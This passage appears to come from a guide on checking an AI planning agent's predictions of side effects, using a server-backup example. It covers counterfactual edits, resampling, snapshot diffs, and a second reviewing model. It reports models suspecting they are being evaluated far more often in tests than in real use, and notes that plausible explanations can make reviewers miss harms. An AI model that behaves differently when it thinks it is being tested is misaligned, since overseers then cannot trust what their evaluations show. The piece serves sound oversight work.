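The most direct check is to change a predicted outcome and see whether the choice changes. The reviewer takes a stored tree, replaces "all backups are intact" with "all backups are intact, but outside contractors can read them", and has the controller score the branch and choose again. Scores vary between runs, so the reviewer needs to repeat the test. If the planner chose to move the backups in 18 of 20 runs before the change and in 4 of 20 afterwards, the statement affects the decision. A drop from 18 to 15 could easily be chance. The reviewer should also try a harmless rewording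 of the same length, in case any change to the text lowers the score.

A large effect shows that the evaluator would have taken the harm into account if the predictor had mentioned it, so the fault in the payroll example lies with the predictor. If there is no effect, the written predictions on that subject don't affect the score, and a reviewer shouldn't be reassured by them. Neither result shows what else influenced the score. The reviewer can look for other influences by adding a hint, such as the manager's remark, and comparing scores with and without it, but this tests only the hints somebody thinks of.

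The model may also recognise an artificial test. Exame describes a study in which six OpenAI models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of sessions in real use. It is therefore better to test with altered copies of real trees than with invented ones. OpenAI has released data and code for many of its monitorability tests, so a reviewer can compare underlying models before choosing one.

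Resampling the tree, which means running the whole search again from the same start, shows which options and harms appear only sometimes. If the contractors appear in 20% of runs, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten runs will include them. If they appear in 1% of runs, the chance is about 10%. If they appear in none of 20 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Resampling can't reveal a harm the model never predicts. Agreement among the runs is useful evidence that the planner is consistent, but it is easy to mistake for evidence that the planner is right.

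Comparing forecasts with results provides information from outside the model. Changes missing from every node matter more to an overseer than the usual accuracy figures. The controller can save a broad snapshot of the server before and after each action, including file permissions and scheduled jobs, and a program can then list every difference the prediction left out. After the backups move, that list would include the new permissions. Over many actions, the lists show what kinds of changes the predictor tends to miss. The comparison comes too late to help with the first action, doesn't cover rejected branches, and detects only changes to things someone chose to include in the snapshot, such as permissions.

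The remaining check can run before the agent acts. The reviewer gives another model the proposed actions and the facts about the server, and prompts it to list consequences the plan doesn't mention. The first prompt is better without the planner's predictions and reasons, because AISI's result suggests that a plausible explanation can make a reviewer miss more.

A reviewer can use past cases to measure how far to trust such a list. Suppose the reviewer collects 50 actions with known side effects, deletes those side effects from the predicted states, and asks the second model to find what is missing. If it finds 35, its detection rate is around 70%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 81%. That rate applies to side effects like those in the collection, which are the kind somebody eventually noticed. An empty list therefore doesn't establish that the plan is safe.

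Most of the consequences on a long list won't happen, and a person who has to read 40 of them for each action will soon stop reading carefully. The controller can shorten the list by testing whatever it can with harmless commands. For example, if the model guesses that other people may be able to read the second disk, the controller can check with one command that lists the disk's permissions, before any files are moved.
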